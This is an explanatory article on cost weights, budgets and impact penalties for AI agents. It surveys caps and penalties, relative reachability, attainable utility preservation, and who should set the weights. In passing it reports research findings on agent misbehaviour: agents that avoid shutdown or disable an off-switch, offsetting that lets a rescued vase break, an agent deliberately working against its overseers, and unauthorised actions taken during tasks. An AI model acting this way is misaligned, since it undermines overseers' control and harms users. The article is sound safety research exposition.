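# Cost weights on AI agent actions: who sets them and how agents get round them

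## What is a cost weight on an agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, usually through software tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition and lists running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents as typical actions. Each request to a program or service, such as sending an email or deleting a file, is a tool call. After each call, the agent reads the result and decides what to do next, so nobody writes out the sequence in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and vendor, picking a category and submitting the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may pause and ask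 whether it should look up the company's policy.

People who hand over work like this want to limit it without approving every step. The simplest limit is a permission. In Anthropic's products, for example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. But a permission doesn't depend on what the agent has already done, so an agent allowed to send email may send one message or four hundred.

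A cost weight is the number that one action of a given kind adds to an agent's running total, and a budget is the most that total may reach. Similar controls are common wherever people manage something scarce or risky. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) cites quotas, approval limits and the risk limits of trading desks, all of which exist because actions that are each permitted may not be safe together.

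### The basic scheme

Write c(a) for the weight of action a, and B for the budget. A ledger, the running record of costs charged so far, starts at zero. Before each action, the software around the agent looks up c(a) and adds it to the total. If the new total is at most B, the action goes ahead and the ledger keeps the new figure. If the total would pass B, the action does not happen, and the agent stops or asks a person. The agent's problem is then:

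maximise E[R] subject to c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B

Here R is the value of the task's result, and a₁ to aₙ are the actions of one run. E stands for the expected value, which is used because the agent cannot be sure how its actions will turn out.

The formula closely resembles a constrained Markov decision process, which is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. This process keeps the reward separate from one or more costs and limits the costs. The limit usually applies to the *expected* total cost, which is weaker than a limit on each run. According to *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system can meet such a budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. Suppose an agent incurs no cost in nine runs and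 a cost of 120 in the tenth. Its average cost is 12, so it satisfies an expected budget of 12. A ledger that applies the limit within each run would have halted the tenth run early. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea in training. It treats the remaining budget, which falls as costs arrive, as part of the situation the system faces and rules out actions that this budget cannot safely cover.

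The check has to come before the action, because an agent that deletes a folder and then finds that the deletion exceeded its budget has checked too late to save the folder. For some costs the timing hardly matters. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own spending, sets a cap on the text a model generates, cuts off any run that exceeds it and counts the run as a failure. A small overshoot in that case wastes only a little computing.

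### An office agent with a budget of 12

For example, an agent might handle email and documents for one employee. Reading anything has weight 0, editing a draft has weight 1, and sending a message or deleting something has weight 4. The budget is 12 per task. These numbers are illustrative, though a published scale also uses 0, 1 and 4. The employee asks the agent to collect the team's travel expenses, send a summary to the accounts department and tidy up afterwards.

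| Action | Weight | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Read eleven receipts in the inbox | 0 | 0 |
| Read the expenses policy | 0 | 0 |
| Write the summary into a draft | 1 | 1 |
| Send a colleague a question about a missing receipt | 4 | 5 |
| Read the reply | 0 | 5 |
| Correct the draft | 1 | 6 |
| Send the summary to accounts | 4 | 10 |
| Delete last month's summary | 4 | would be 14: stop and ask |

When the agent stops, it has finished the main work and has 2 units left, enough for two more edits and any amount of reading. It needs a person's consent for the deletion. If the person agrees, somebody has to decide how the approval affects the ledger. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design leaves the ordinary budget alone and charges the approved action to a separate, audited allowance, so the record shows that a person chose the extra exposure.

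The budget guarantees that 4s + e never exceeds 12, where s is the number of sends and deletions and e is the number of edits, so no task includes more than three sends or deletions. It doesn't restrict what the messages contain or check whether anyone needed a deleted file. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make the same distinction about their own ledger, which prevents overspending in the units its designers declared, while the actual loss depends on how well the designers set the prices.

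### Caps and penalties

A budget is a cap. The main alternative is a penalty, which multiplies the total cost by some rate λ and subtracts it from the reward:

maximise E[R − λ(c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ))]

An agent may accept a penalty if it expects enough reward in return. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for training robots to avoid hazards, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a collision penalty of −100, which an agent may still accept when it expects more reward elsewhere. OpenAI's remedy was to set an acceptable collision rate first, then let training raise the fine until the car met that rate.

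Suppose that every email the office agent sends adds 5 to the value of the result, and that λ is 1. Each email then has a cost of 4, so the agent sends as many as it can, whereas under the cap it sends three. No value of λ makes it prefer exactly three, because above 1.25 it sends none and below 1.25 it still sends as many as it can.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a result of this kind for a small curved problem. The task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. Any penalty coefficient below 1 drives x to π/2, which breaks the limit. Any coefficient above 1 drives x to 0, where sin x is 0 and so further below the limit than it needs to be. No coefficient gives the right answer, which lies between these two values of x.

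Many real tasks are easier than this. If the fourth email is worth less than the third, some λ does give three emails, but finding it requires knowing what each email is worth. Economists and engineers call the critical value the shadow price, which is the performance lost to the last bit of compliance. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured one in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*. Their controllers heated and cooled simulated buildings, trying to keep every room within a comfortable range and energy and carbon costs low. One version considered only actions that it predicted would keep the rooms in range, and the other was penalised for leaving it. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the two performed almost identically on the 30 training scenarios. At 3,000 the penalised controller accepted about six times the loss of comfort to save 3%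 on energy and carbon, and at 1,000 it in effect stopped maintaining comfort. On 48 buildings not used for tuning, even the weight of 10,000 did 3.9% worse than the strict version, because the shadow price differed from building to building. The percentages are specific to heating systems, but the same problem applies to any agent whose tasks vary, since a penalty rate that deters deletion in one task may be too low to deter it in the next.

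Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a rule just as surely as raising a stated limit from 12 to 20 does, but less visibly, because it can pass for routine tuning.

Penalties are still useful. When Chen and colleagues rescored their runs as if comfort mattered very little, the penalised controller beat the strict one by up to 28%, so a cap suits requirements that matter more than what is given up to meet them. A cap also gives the agent no reason to use less than the cap allows, since a task that ends at 12 is as acceptable as one that ends at 1. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents choose between cheap and expensive tools, combines a budget that the agent must not exceed with a cost term that rewards it for staying well below that budget.

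### Resources used and harm done

The word "cost" covers two things that a weight can measure. One is the resources that an action uses up, such as money, time or tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The other is the harm that the action could do. (A weight of this second kind is a price set in advance for a type of action, whereas a formal impact measure starts from the effects themselves.)

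Research on agent budgets mostly concerns resources. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives each tool a price and charges it on every call. Lin and colleagues distinguish an internal budget, the tokens a model uses for its own reasoning, from an external budget of the money, time and inventory its actions commit. Even the external budget measures only the resources consumed, so it can miss a great deal of damage done by an agent that consumes very little.

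Google's limits on programs that use Gmail show how far a measure of resource use can differ from a measure of harm. Google counts every request in quota units, which it defines as a measure of resource usage. Sending a message uses 100 units, reading one uses 20, and permanently deleting one uses 10. Moving a message to the trash uses 20, twice as many as deleting it permanently, although Google warns on its reference page *Method: users.messages.delete* that the deletion cannot be undone and recommends the trash instead. These figures may be sensible measures of load on a mail system, but as harm weights they would push an agent towards the irreversible option. Safety does play some part in the quotas: when Google began to adjust them on May 1, 2026, it named abuse and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning bulk copying of data out of its services, among the risks.

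*EcoAgent-Bench* has a similar reversal, giving its highest cost weight to handing a question to a human. That is reasonable as a measure of resources, because human time is expensive, but on a scale of harm, asking a person would rank among an agent's lowest-weighted actions.

A resource budget therefore does not by itself limit harm. Let r(a) be the resources that an action uses and h(a) the harm it can do. A cap of B on total resources limits total harm only if some number k satisfies h(a) ≤ k·r(a) for every available action, in which case total harm is at most k·B. The action that can do the most harm per unit of resources determines how large k must be. If one call that uses few resources can wipe a customer database, k is so large that the bound is useless. A cap on total cost weight does not limit resource use either. Reading has a cost weight of 0 for the office agent, so it could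 read documents all night, using a great many tokens, and its ledger would still stand at 0.

A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness, because it counts an irreversible call the same as any other. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and had Claude classify each one separately. About 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

Designers can respond by keeping several budgets at once. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, proposes a budget with four components: tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The first three are running sums, and the agent must stop and hand over to a person when any of them passes its limit. The risk component instead requires that each action that changes the system have at most a probability ε of breaking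 a policy or a safety condition. This per-action limit does not account for earlier actions, so small risks can add up. With ε at 1%, a hundred independent changes that each just meet the limit have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation. Bilal and colleagues offer the scheme as a template, and none of the systems they surveyed had tested it as a whole.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler keep a running total of harm and charge each action against a budget. The charge is a pessimistic estimate of the loss that would remain after every available refund, reversal or repair. In their simulation of purchasing agents, a company recovers on average three quarters of the value of a mistaken purchase. The charge is still 52% of the value, because the loss is larger than that in one case in twenty. A $15,000 order therefore uses up $7,800 of the budget. Where money, lost data, interrupted service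 and legal exposure have no common unit, the charge can be a list of numbers.

### What every scheme has to settle

The designer of a cost-weight scheme has to decide what counts as one action, how much each action costs, whose actions count toward the total, and over what period.

It can be unclear what counts as one action. A model may issue several commands in a single turn. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents divide a shared budget among problems, deducts from the budget for each executed command but not for routine file operations, and shows the agent its remaining balance. Gmail has one request for deleting a single message and another for deleting many. The office agent's rule, "deleting something has weight 4", does not specify whether a request to delete many messages has weight 4 in total or 4 for each message.

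Setting the cost means choosing a scale as well as a number. Embabel, a software framework for building agents, gives each action a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is "the most expensive imaginable". That may be enough for comparing two actions. Adding costs up in a ledger, however, is only valid if four edits at weight 1 are as serious as one deletion at weight 4. The designer must also choose whether to assign the cost to the tool or to its effect. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler contrast a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. A single cost high enough to be safe for the contract would be far too high for the draft.

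Finally, whoever sets the total must decide whose actions count towards it and over what period. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler keep a ledger for each agent, for its workflow and for the organisation behind both, and an action must fit within the limits of all three. They say short periods restrain sudden bursts and long ones restrain slow campaigns. Google sets one per-minute limit for each user and another for each project, and adds a daily threshold above which it plans to charge money. A project running at its full rate would reach that threshold in about 67 minutes. The period matters as much as the weights for the office agent. It can send three messages a day without asking anyone if it has 12 units per day, but thirty if it has 12 units per task and does ten tasks a day.

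## How does charging for actions compare with measuring their effects?

Whoever draws up a table of cost weights has to think of the harmful kinds of action in advance. From the mid-2010s, a few researchers looked for a formula, which they called an impact measure, that would make a list of harmful actions unnecessary. It would penalise the difference between the world after an agent has acted and the world as it would otherwise have been. The researchers wanted to prevent side effects, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes as disruptions that the agent's objective does not require. For example, a robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked around, but not if it breaks eggs to make an omelette.

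An impact measure has two parts. The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison with the actual state. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the two into a number.

### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR

where u is the value of the task, R is the AI's impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no success at the task could pay for an unlimited impact.

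Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever manages to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the gas blocking it. For the deviation measure they describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is then

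R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a complete set of values for those variables and the maximum runs over all such sets. If one set of readings has a 2% chance with the AI off and a 5% chance with it on, R is at least 0.03. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates how its own existence shifts their probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that with enough variables an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. People still have to choose the variables with care. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one, for example, because it differs as soon as the AI is on.

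### Options lost and options changed

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the list of variables with a question about options: which states of the world can the agent still get to? They tested the idea in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. At each step the agent receives

r − β·d(s; s′)

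where r is the task reward, s the state the agent has reached, s′ the baseline state and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the quickest route from s to another state x takes N steps. The reachability of x from s, written reach(s, x), is then γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.99, and it is 0 if there is no route. (When outcomes are uncertain, it is the best expected value of γᴺ.) Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

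d(s; s′) = average over x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The average matters because a cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In one gridworld, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can't return to its starting position whichever way it pushes. Under the cruder measure, it took the shortest path and left the box permanently stuck in a corner, whereas under relative reachability it took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

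Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, generalises this from reaching states to achieving goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

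Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises R − λ·Penalty/Scale, where R is now the task reward, λ the strength of the penalty and Scale a normalising factor. The baseline is stepwise: it compares each action with skipping that one action, whereas a plain inaction baseline supposes that the agent has done nothing since the start.

The penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being shut down keeps many options, so a formula that penalizes only losses gives it no reason to accept shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds, the full version of AUP avoided every side effect, including disabling an off-switch, while relative reachability with a plain inaction baseline failed two of the five tests. AUP needed only five random auxiliary goals, none related to vases or switches. Turner and colleagues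 took this as a sign that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can determine whether a penalty prevents or causes harm. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

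In a version with only three states, the vase is on the belt, safe on the floor, or broken. Suppose that a safe vase is three steps from being broken, one for the agent to push it back and two for the belt to carry it over the edge, and that γ is 0.99. The plain inaction baseline compares the agent's world with one where the vase has already broken. In that baseline world, the state "broken" has reachability 1 and the other two have 0. From a safe vase, "broken" has reachability 0.99³, or 0.970. The agent has therefore made one state slightly harder to reach, and d is (1 − 0.970)/3, about 0.01, at every step for as long as the vase survives.

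Over ten steps that adds up to a penalty of 0.1, before multiplying by β. If the agent puts the vase back, the penalty is about 0.007 and then 0.003 while the belt runs, and zero after that. The agent has already received its 50 points by then, so its best plan is to rescue the vase, take the reward and then let the vase break. Researchers call this behaviour offsetting, and it appeared in the experiments. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 in this gridworld, and an agent with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0.

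The stepwise baseline removes the problem. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone. Pushing it back leads to a broken vase, from which the agent can reach neither "safe" nor "on the belt", so d at that point is (1 + 0.99)/3, or 0.66. With relative reachability, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 also saves the vase, because "broken" is then fully reachable from "safe" and the rescue incurs no penalty.

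Krakovna later turned against the stepwise baseline. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, it would stay open if the agent did nothing, so the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for closing it, even if the wind or a burglar may come in. She now blamed the broken vase partly on the task reward, which rewarded the act of rescue when it should have rewarded an intact vase, and she said none of the available baselines satisfied her.

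### What the measures need

Formulas that measure an action's effects need a model that predicts what the action leads to, a baseline, and a way to compare the two. All three are available in gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator for the results of inaction and computed reachability between all pairs of states. The version of AUP that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with the baseline only one step ahead, before the shutdown happened.

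An agent that handles email has too many possible states to list. If it can keep, trash or permanently delete each of 100 messages, the inbox alone has 3¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. AUP avoids the list because it needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, but those functions must still predict what follows from a sent message, which depends on what the recipient believes and does next. The effects of a payment are also hard to predict, because whether the agent can get the money back depends on the supplier. Code is the easiest of the three, since a developer can often run a change on a copy of the system and compare the results, though this doesn't show how the change would affect customers.

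Choosing a baseline to measure effects against is no easier. "Doing nothing" is a well-defined action in a grid world, but an agent that stopped halfway through transferring a database would leave it half transferred. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If effects are measured against that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to define that for each task.

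*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, largely because they need states that the agent can observe. But Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that AUP scales to complex environments. The most complex test Krakovna could name in 2021 was SafeLife, a larger grid-based game, and she found the results encouraging.

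### Few applications to language-model agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 that applies these measures to language-model agents is scarce. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. A group of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, scores them too. The penalty has the form of AUP's:

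Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ. After each action it receives a reported loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where α is the failure rate the user will tolerate and η is a step size. With α at 5%, a complete failure raises λ by 0.95η and a safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so λ stays level on average when one action in twenty fails completely.

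Overman and Bayati tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that deliberately worked against them. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations with little loss of reward. Failure rates came close to the target in both tests. But the formula now compares opinions about actions instead of futures, so it is closer to a cost weight that a panel sets anew for each action than to relative reachability. The guarantee also applies to the long-run average, in which a ruinous action counts as one loss of at most 1.

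In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts AUP to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. This version measures how far an action shifts the expected value of each auxiliary goal under the agent's beliefs. This measure is one of five components in the agent's objective, ranked below obedience, access to the off-switch and honesty, and above the task. Nayebi proves that the ranking holds if the components' weights are far enough apart.

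Most other recent work measures side effects after they have happened. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong object or contacting the wrong person, occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 38.8% of runs with ambiguous instructions. Models that completed similar shares of their tasks differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took such actions. The benchmark detects these actions by checking the record of each run against task-specific rules about what the user had authorised, rather than by applying a general formula for impact. In *HarvestBench* (2026), the side effect is the killing of animals, and the benchmark records whether a model will give something up to avoid it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a related quantity, empowerment,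 which is the degree of control an agent has over what happens next. It uses the estimate to evaluate agents, not to penalise them.

### Hand-chosen numbers return

Turner first proposed AUP in 2018, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post he signed TurnTrout. It contains something very like a budget. The designer picks a small reference action, in his example sending a signal to a device that makes one paperclip, and the agent computes the penalty for that action. This is the impact unit. The designer then allows the agent N units, and the agent maximises

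u − (total penalty)/(N × impact unit)

Since u lies between 0 and 1, any plan that costs more than N units scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so the penalty works as a cap.

The size of the cap depends on the reference action. Suppose the reference action is making a paperclip, which has a penalty of 0.001, while sending an email has a penalty of 0.002, and N is 10. The agent can then send five emails. If the reference action had twice the impact, it could send ten. Turner suggested taking the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions, to avoid setting the unit too large by accident. A commenter under the post worried that the unit could instead be too small, because people might fully accept the reference action while every other action made them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Since a switched-off agent can achieve nothing, those other actions would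 carry penalties far above the unit, and the agent could do nothing useful. In the first version, the designer could also raise the penalty just by dividing a plan into finer steps.

Turner proposed choosing N by starting small and raising it until the agent became useful. He conceded that he saw no way to find the right level without bringing in human values. A few years earlier, Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that such tuning could skip the safe range. A designer who gradually lowers μ might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might go straight into the dangerous range.

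The later papers have similar settings. Turner and colleagues let the designer base Scale on either the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals or the penalty of "some mild action", and their default for λ is 0.67. When Scale was based on total ability and λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing earned it 1 − λ, which is negative. Nayebi requires the weight on low impact to be more than 2B/|c| times the weight on the task, where B is a bound on how much the task can be worth and |c| is a constant between 0 and 1. If B is 10 and |c| is 0.1, that factor is 200.

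Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 in each gridworld and kept the one that performed best. They judged performance by a score hidden from the agent, which reflected what the designers wanted, including an unbroken vase. This is a reasonable way to find out how well a penalty can work at its best, but it means the designers used their knowledge of the side effect to tune a measure meant to spare them from specifying side effects. Krakovna and colleagues also suggested that a practical version should weight some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback to learn the weights, which would again be cost weights, but on outcomes instead of actions.

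### What action weights gain and lose

A table of action weights needs no model of the world and no baseline, and checking it before each action takes almost no computation. Anyone can see that a deletion has weight 4 and dispute it, and an auditor can recompute the charges from the log. An impact penalty is harder to check because the agent usually calculates it from its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about what would happen if their AI changed the part of itself that estimates probabilities, since their impact penalty, R, depends on those estimates.

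The drawback of this simplicity is that the weight doesn't depend on the target. Deleting a duplicate file and deleting the only copy of a contract both add 4 to the office agent's ledger. Relative reachability would distinguish them, given a good enough model, because the agent can recreate the duplicate in one step but can't recreate the contract. The damage in *Task Success Is Not Enough* often came from a normal operation applied to the wrong object or recipient, for which a ledger would have recorded a normal charge. Labels on tools don't solve this, because they describe the tool and not the file it is about to delete. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the standard treats these labels as advisory.

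Charging for actions also misses harm from not acting. If the office agent reads a warning that a payment is due tomorrow and ignores it, its total charge stays at 0. Impact measures with an inaction baseline miss this harm too, because they define the penalty for doing nothing as zero. A baseline fixed at the starting state would penalize some omissions, but it creates a worse problem. In a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, agents using that baseline with relative reachability took the sushi off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it exists, and relative reachability penalizes that loss.

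Action weights avoid the offsetting problem, because undoing an action never restores the units it used. But they share the difficulty shown in the open-door example. If the office agent sends a wrong figure to the accounts department, the correction uses another 4 units, so an agent with only 2 left can't send it without asking.

### Are impact measures worth pursuing?

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) call a formal definition of low impact "elusive". Vaniver offered a pessimistic explanation in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started on the forum LessWrong. Vaniver argued that dividing a problem in two helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. Telling an AI to score high on a goal and low on a cost works only if people have specified both correctly, so they still face the original problem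 of specifying what they care about.

Daniel Filan, who also hosts AXRP, argued that any computer that does something important will change the weather, the timing of people's days and eventually which children are born. A cost term that measures impact can ignore such changes only if it describes the world much as people do when they judge what matters. Filan suspected that supplying this description would take as much human input as teaching the AI human values directly, and would make the impact measure unnecessary. Rohin Shah, another researcher, doubted that one measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI able to do useful work.

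Krakovna accepted much of this, telling AXRP that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. In the LessWrong discussion, she replied that independence was never essential. Designing an impact measure has to be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, she wrote, and a rough sample of what people care about might be enough. She also argued that a separate term for low impact would make an AI's objective easier for people to read. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* adds that some critics may be faulting these measures for failing at something their designers never intended. The penalties are meant to prevent catastrophes, and an AI that avoids catastrophes may still do ordinary damage. Wei Dai, a critic in the same LessWrong discussion, argued that with this limited aim, nobody could safely use such an AI for everyday jobs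 like inventing a better widget.

Turner ended up between the two camps. Writing later as TurnTrout, he was "not that excited" about restraining advanced AI with impact measures. One reason was that competition would tempt developers to weaken or drop the penalty, and the first to weaken it too much could undo everyone else's caution. He valued the research mainly because it had clarified what impact and power mean.

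Vaniver's objection also applies to action weights, since a budget of 12 limits harm only as well as the weights reflect the harm each action does. Krakovna's reply defends the weights better than it defends the formal measures, because a table of weights isn't meant to be independent of human values. Its designer can decide that a deletion should weigh more than an edit without a theory of everything the employee cares about. It is harder to decide that a deletion should weigh exactly four times as much, and none of the formal measures supplies that number.

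## Who sets the weights, and on what grounds?

Somebody has to decide that one deletion counts as much as four edits. That could be the maker of the tool, the developer of the framework the agent runs on, the company that deploys the agent, the user, or a regulator. They know different things, and most of them benefit from a low weight while other people bear part of the harm.

### What each party knows and gains

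The maker of a tool knows best what it does, such as whether "delete" erases a file or moves it to a trash folder. The Model Context Protocol lets the maker label the tool accordingly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the application running the agent may approve a read-only tool without asking the user, but should ask before using a destructive one. The maker therefore benefits from labelling a tool read-only, because it runs with fewer interruptions, but if the label is wrong, the damage is to the user's files. To guard against this, the protocol requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted supplier (*When Neither Side Confirms*, 2026), and a tool without labels counts as destructive.

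For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools from 4,838 public servers in July 2026. One publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every label on all of them. Among the rest, 47.2% had no labels at all. The label for destructive operations is meaningful only on a tool that can change things, and only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful one. Makers declared a destructive operation for 3.1% of all tools, or about a quarter of that 12.9%. Trofimov and Novikov never ran the tools, so they couldn't determine how many of the reassuring labels are false, though many tools do only read. Makers' labels would therefore provide little basis for a table of weights.

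A framework author has to choose default weights before knowing which tools anyone will connect. Low defaults probably help a framework gain users, since developers trying it want to see an agent finish a task, and the harm from a bad default falls on companies and customers the author never meets. The application's developer also decides what happens after a tool has its label. Some applications have no way for a tool to send the user a question, and the protocol doesn't specify whether the tool should then go ahead or refuse.

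*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that the deploying company often knows the field of use better than the model's developer or even the user. The company can find out which folder holds the signed contracts and what a wrong invoice costs. It also saves staff time whenever the agent doesn't have to stop and ask. Suppose a bad edit does 1 unit of harm, all of it to the company, and a mistaken deletion does 4 units, 1 to the company and 3 to a customer. A company that counts only its own losses will give both actions the same weight.

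Users know things that no table contains, such as which file is the only copy, but they rarely know how a tool works. Low weights save them time, but they bear the harm when the agent deletes their own files, so they have some reason to set the weight on deletion properly. They have less reason to do so for messages that reveal a colleague's private details.

A regulator could compare accidents across many companies and would gain little from any one agent's speed. But it knows nothing about a particular office's files, so it could set only broad tiers or a minimum weight for a few kinds of action, such as payments. It may also have an interest in setting weights too high, because people blame regulators more often for accidents they allowed than for work they prevented.

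Shavit and colleagues give an example of how responsibility can be unclear when many parties are involved. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it buy things, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each of them can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. For weights, this suggests that whoever will have to pay if a weight is too low should make the final decision. In many cases that would be the deploying company, which would use the tool maker's label as one piece of evidence.

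### A rubric with three tiers

The office agent's weights of 0, 1 and 4 match a scale in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026). Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, controls which tools an agent can see at each step of a task, and it needs a risk tier for every tool. They chose the tiers by asking whether people can reverse the action, whether outsiders can see it, and whether it transfers anything of value.

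| Tier | Weight | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | search, read, check, summarise |
| Medium | 1 | create a draft, move a file, update a calendar event |
| High | 4 | send an email, delete, share a file, transfer money |

Two annotators applied the rubric separately to a registry of about 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They disagreed, for example, about whether creating a draft is low or medium, and about whether updating an event becomes high when the event is a legal deadline. The rule for such cases was to take the higher tier. Iyer and Suresh Babu argue that a label that is too high only adds a confirmation step, whereas one that is too low can give the agent access to a dangerous tool.

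That argument is weaker for a budget, where an action with too high a weight uses up units the agent needs later. If the weight on the office agent's edits rose from 1 to 4, its first draft, question to a colleague and correction would use all 12 units, and it would have to stop before sending the summary to accounts.

In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much annotators disagree by having three AI systems label 6,108 tools from their names and descriptions, using five levels from "safe" to "critical". All three systems chose the same level for 84.4% of the tools in a collection with standardised descriptions, but for only 45.7% in a collection with vaguer ones. Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.856 for the first collection and 0.523 for the second.

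A human expert then labelled 150 of the tools without seeing the released labels. The expert chose the same level for 60% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. Most of the larger disagreements concerned tools whose descriptions did not make clear how much personal, financial or health data they could reach, and the expert tended to give these tools the higher level. Such disagreements matter because moving a tool from medium to high on the 0, 1 and 4 scale quadruples its weight.

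People who agree on each action's level can still disagree about what number each level should get. Li and colleagues space their five levels evenly, so that level r becomes (r − 1)/4. Level 3, which includes lasting changes to data, becomes 0.5, and level 5, which includes system intrusion, becomes 1. They use these values only to rank tools and never add them up, so the even spacing does little harm there. In a ledger, which does add them up, two lasting changes to data would count as much as one system intrusion.

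### Weights as exchange rates

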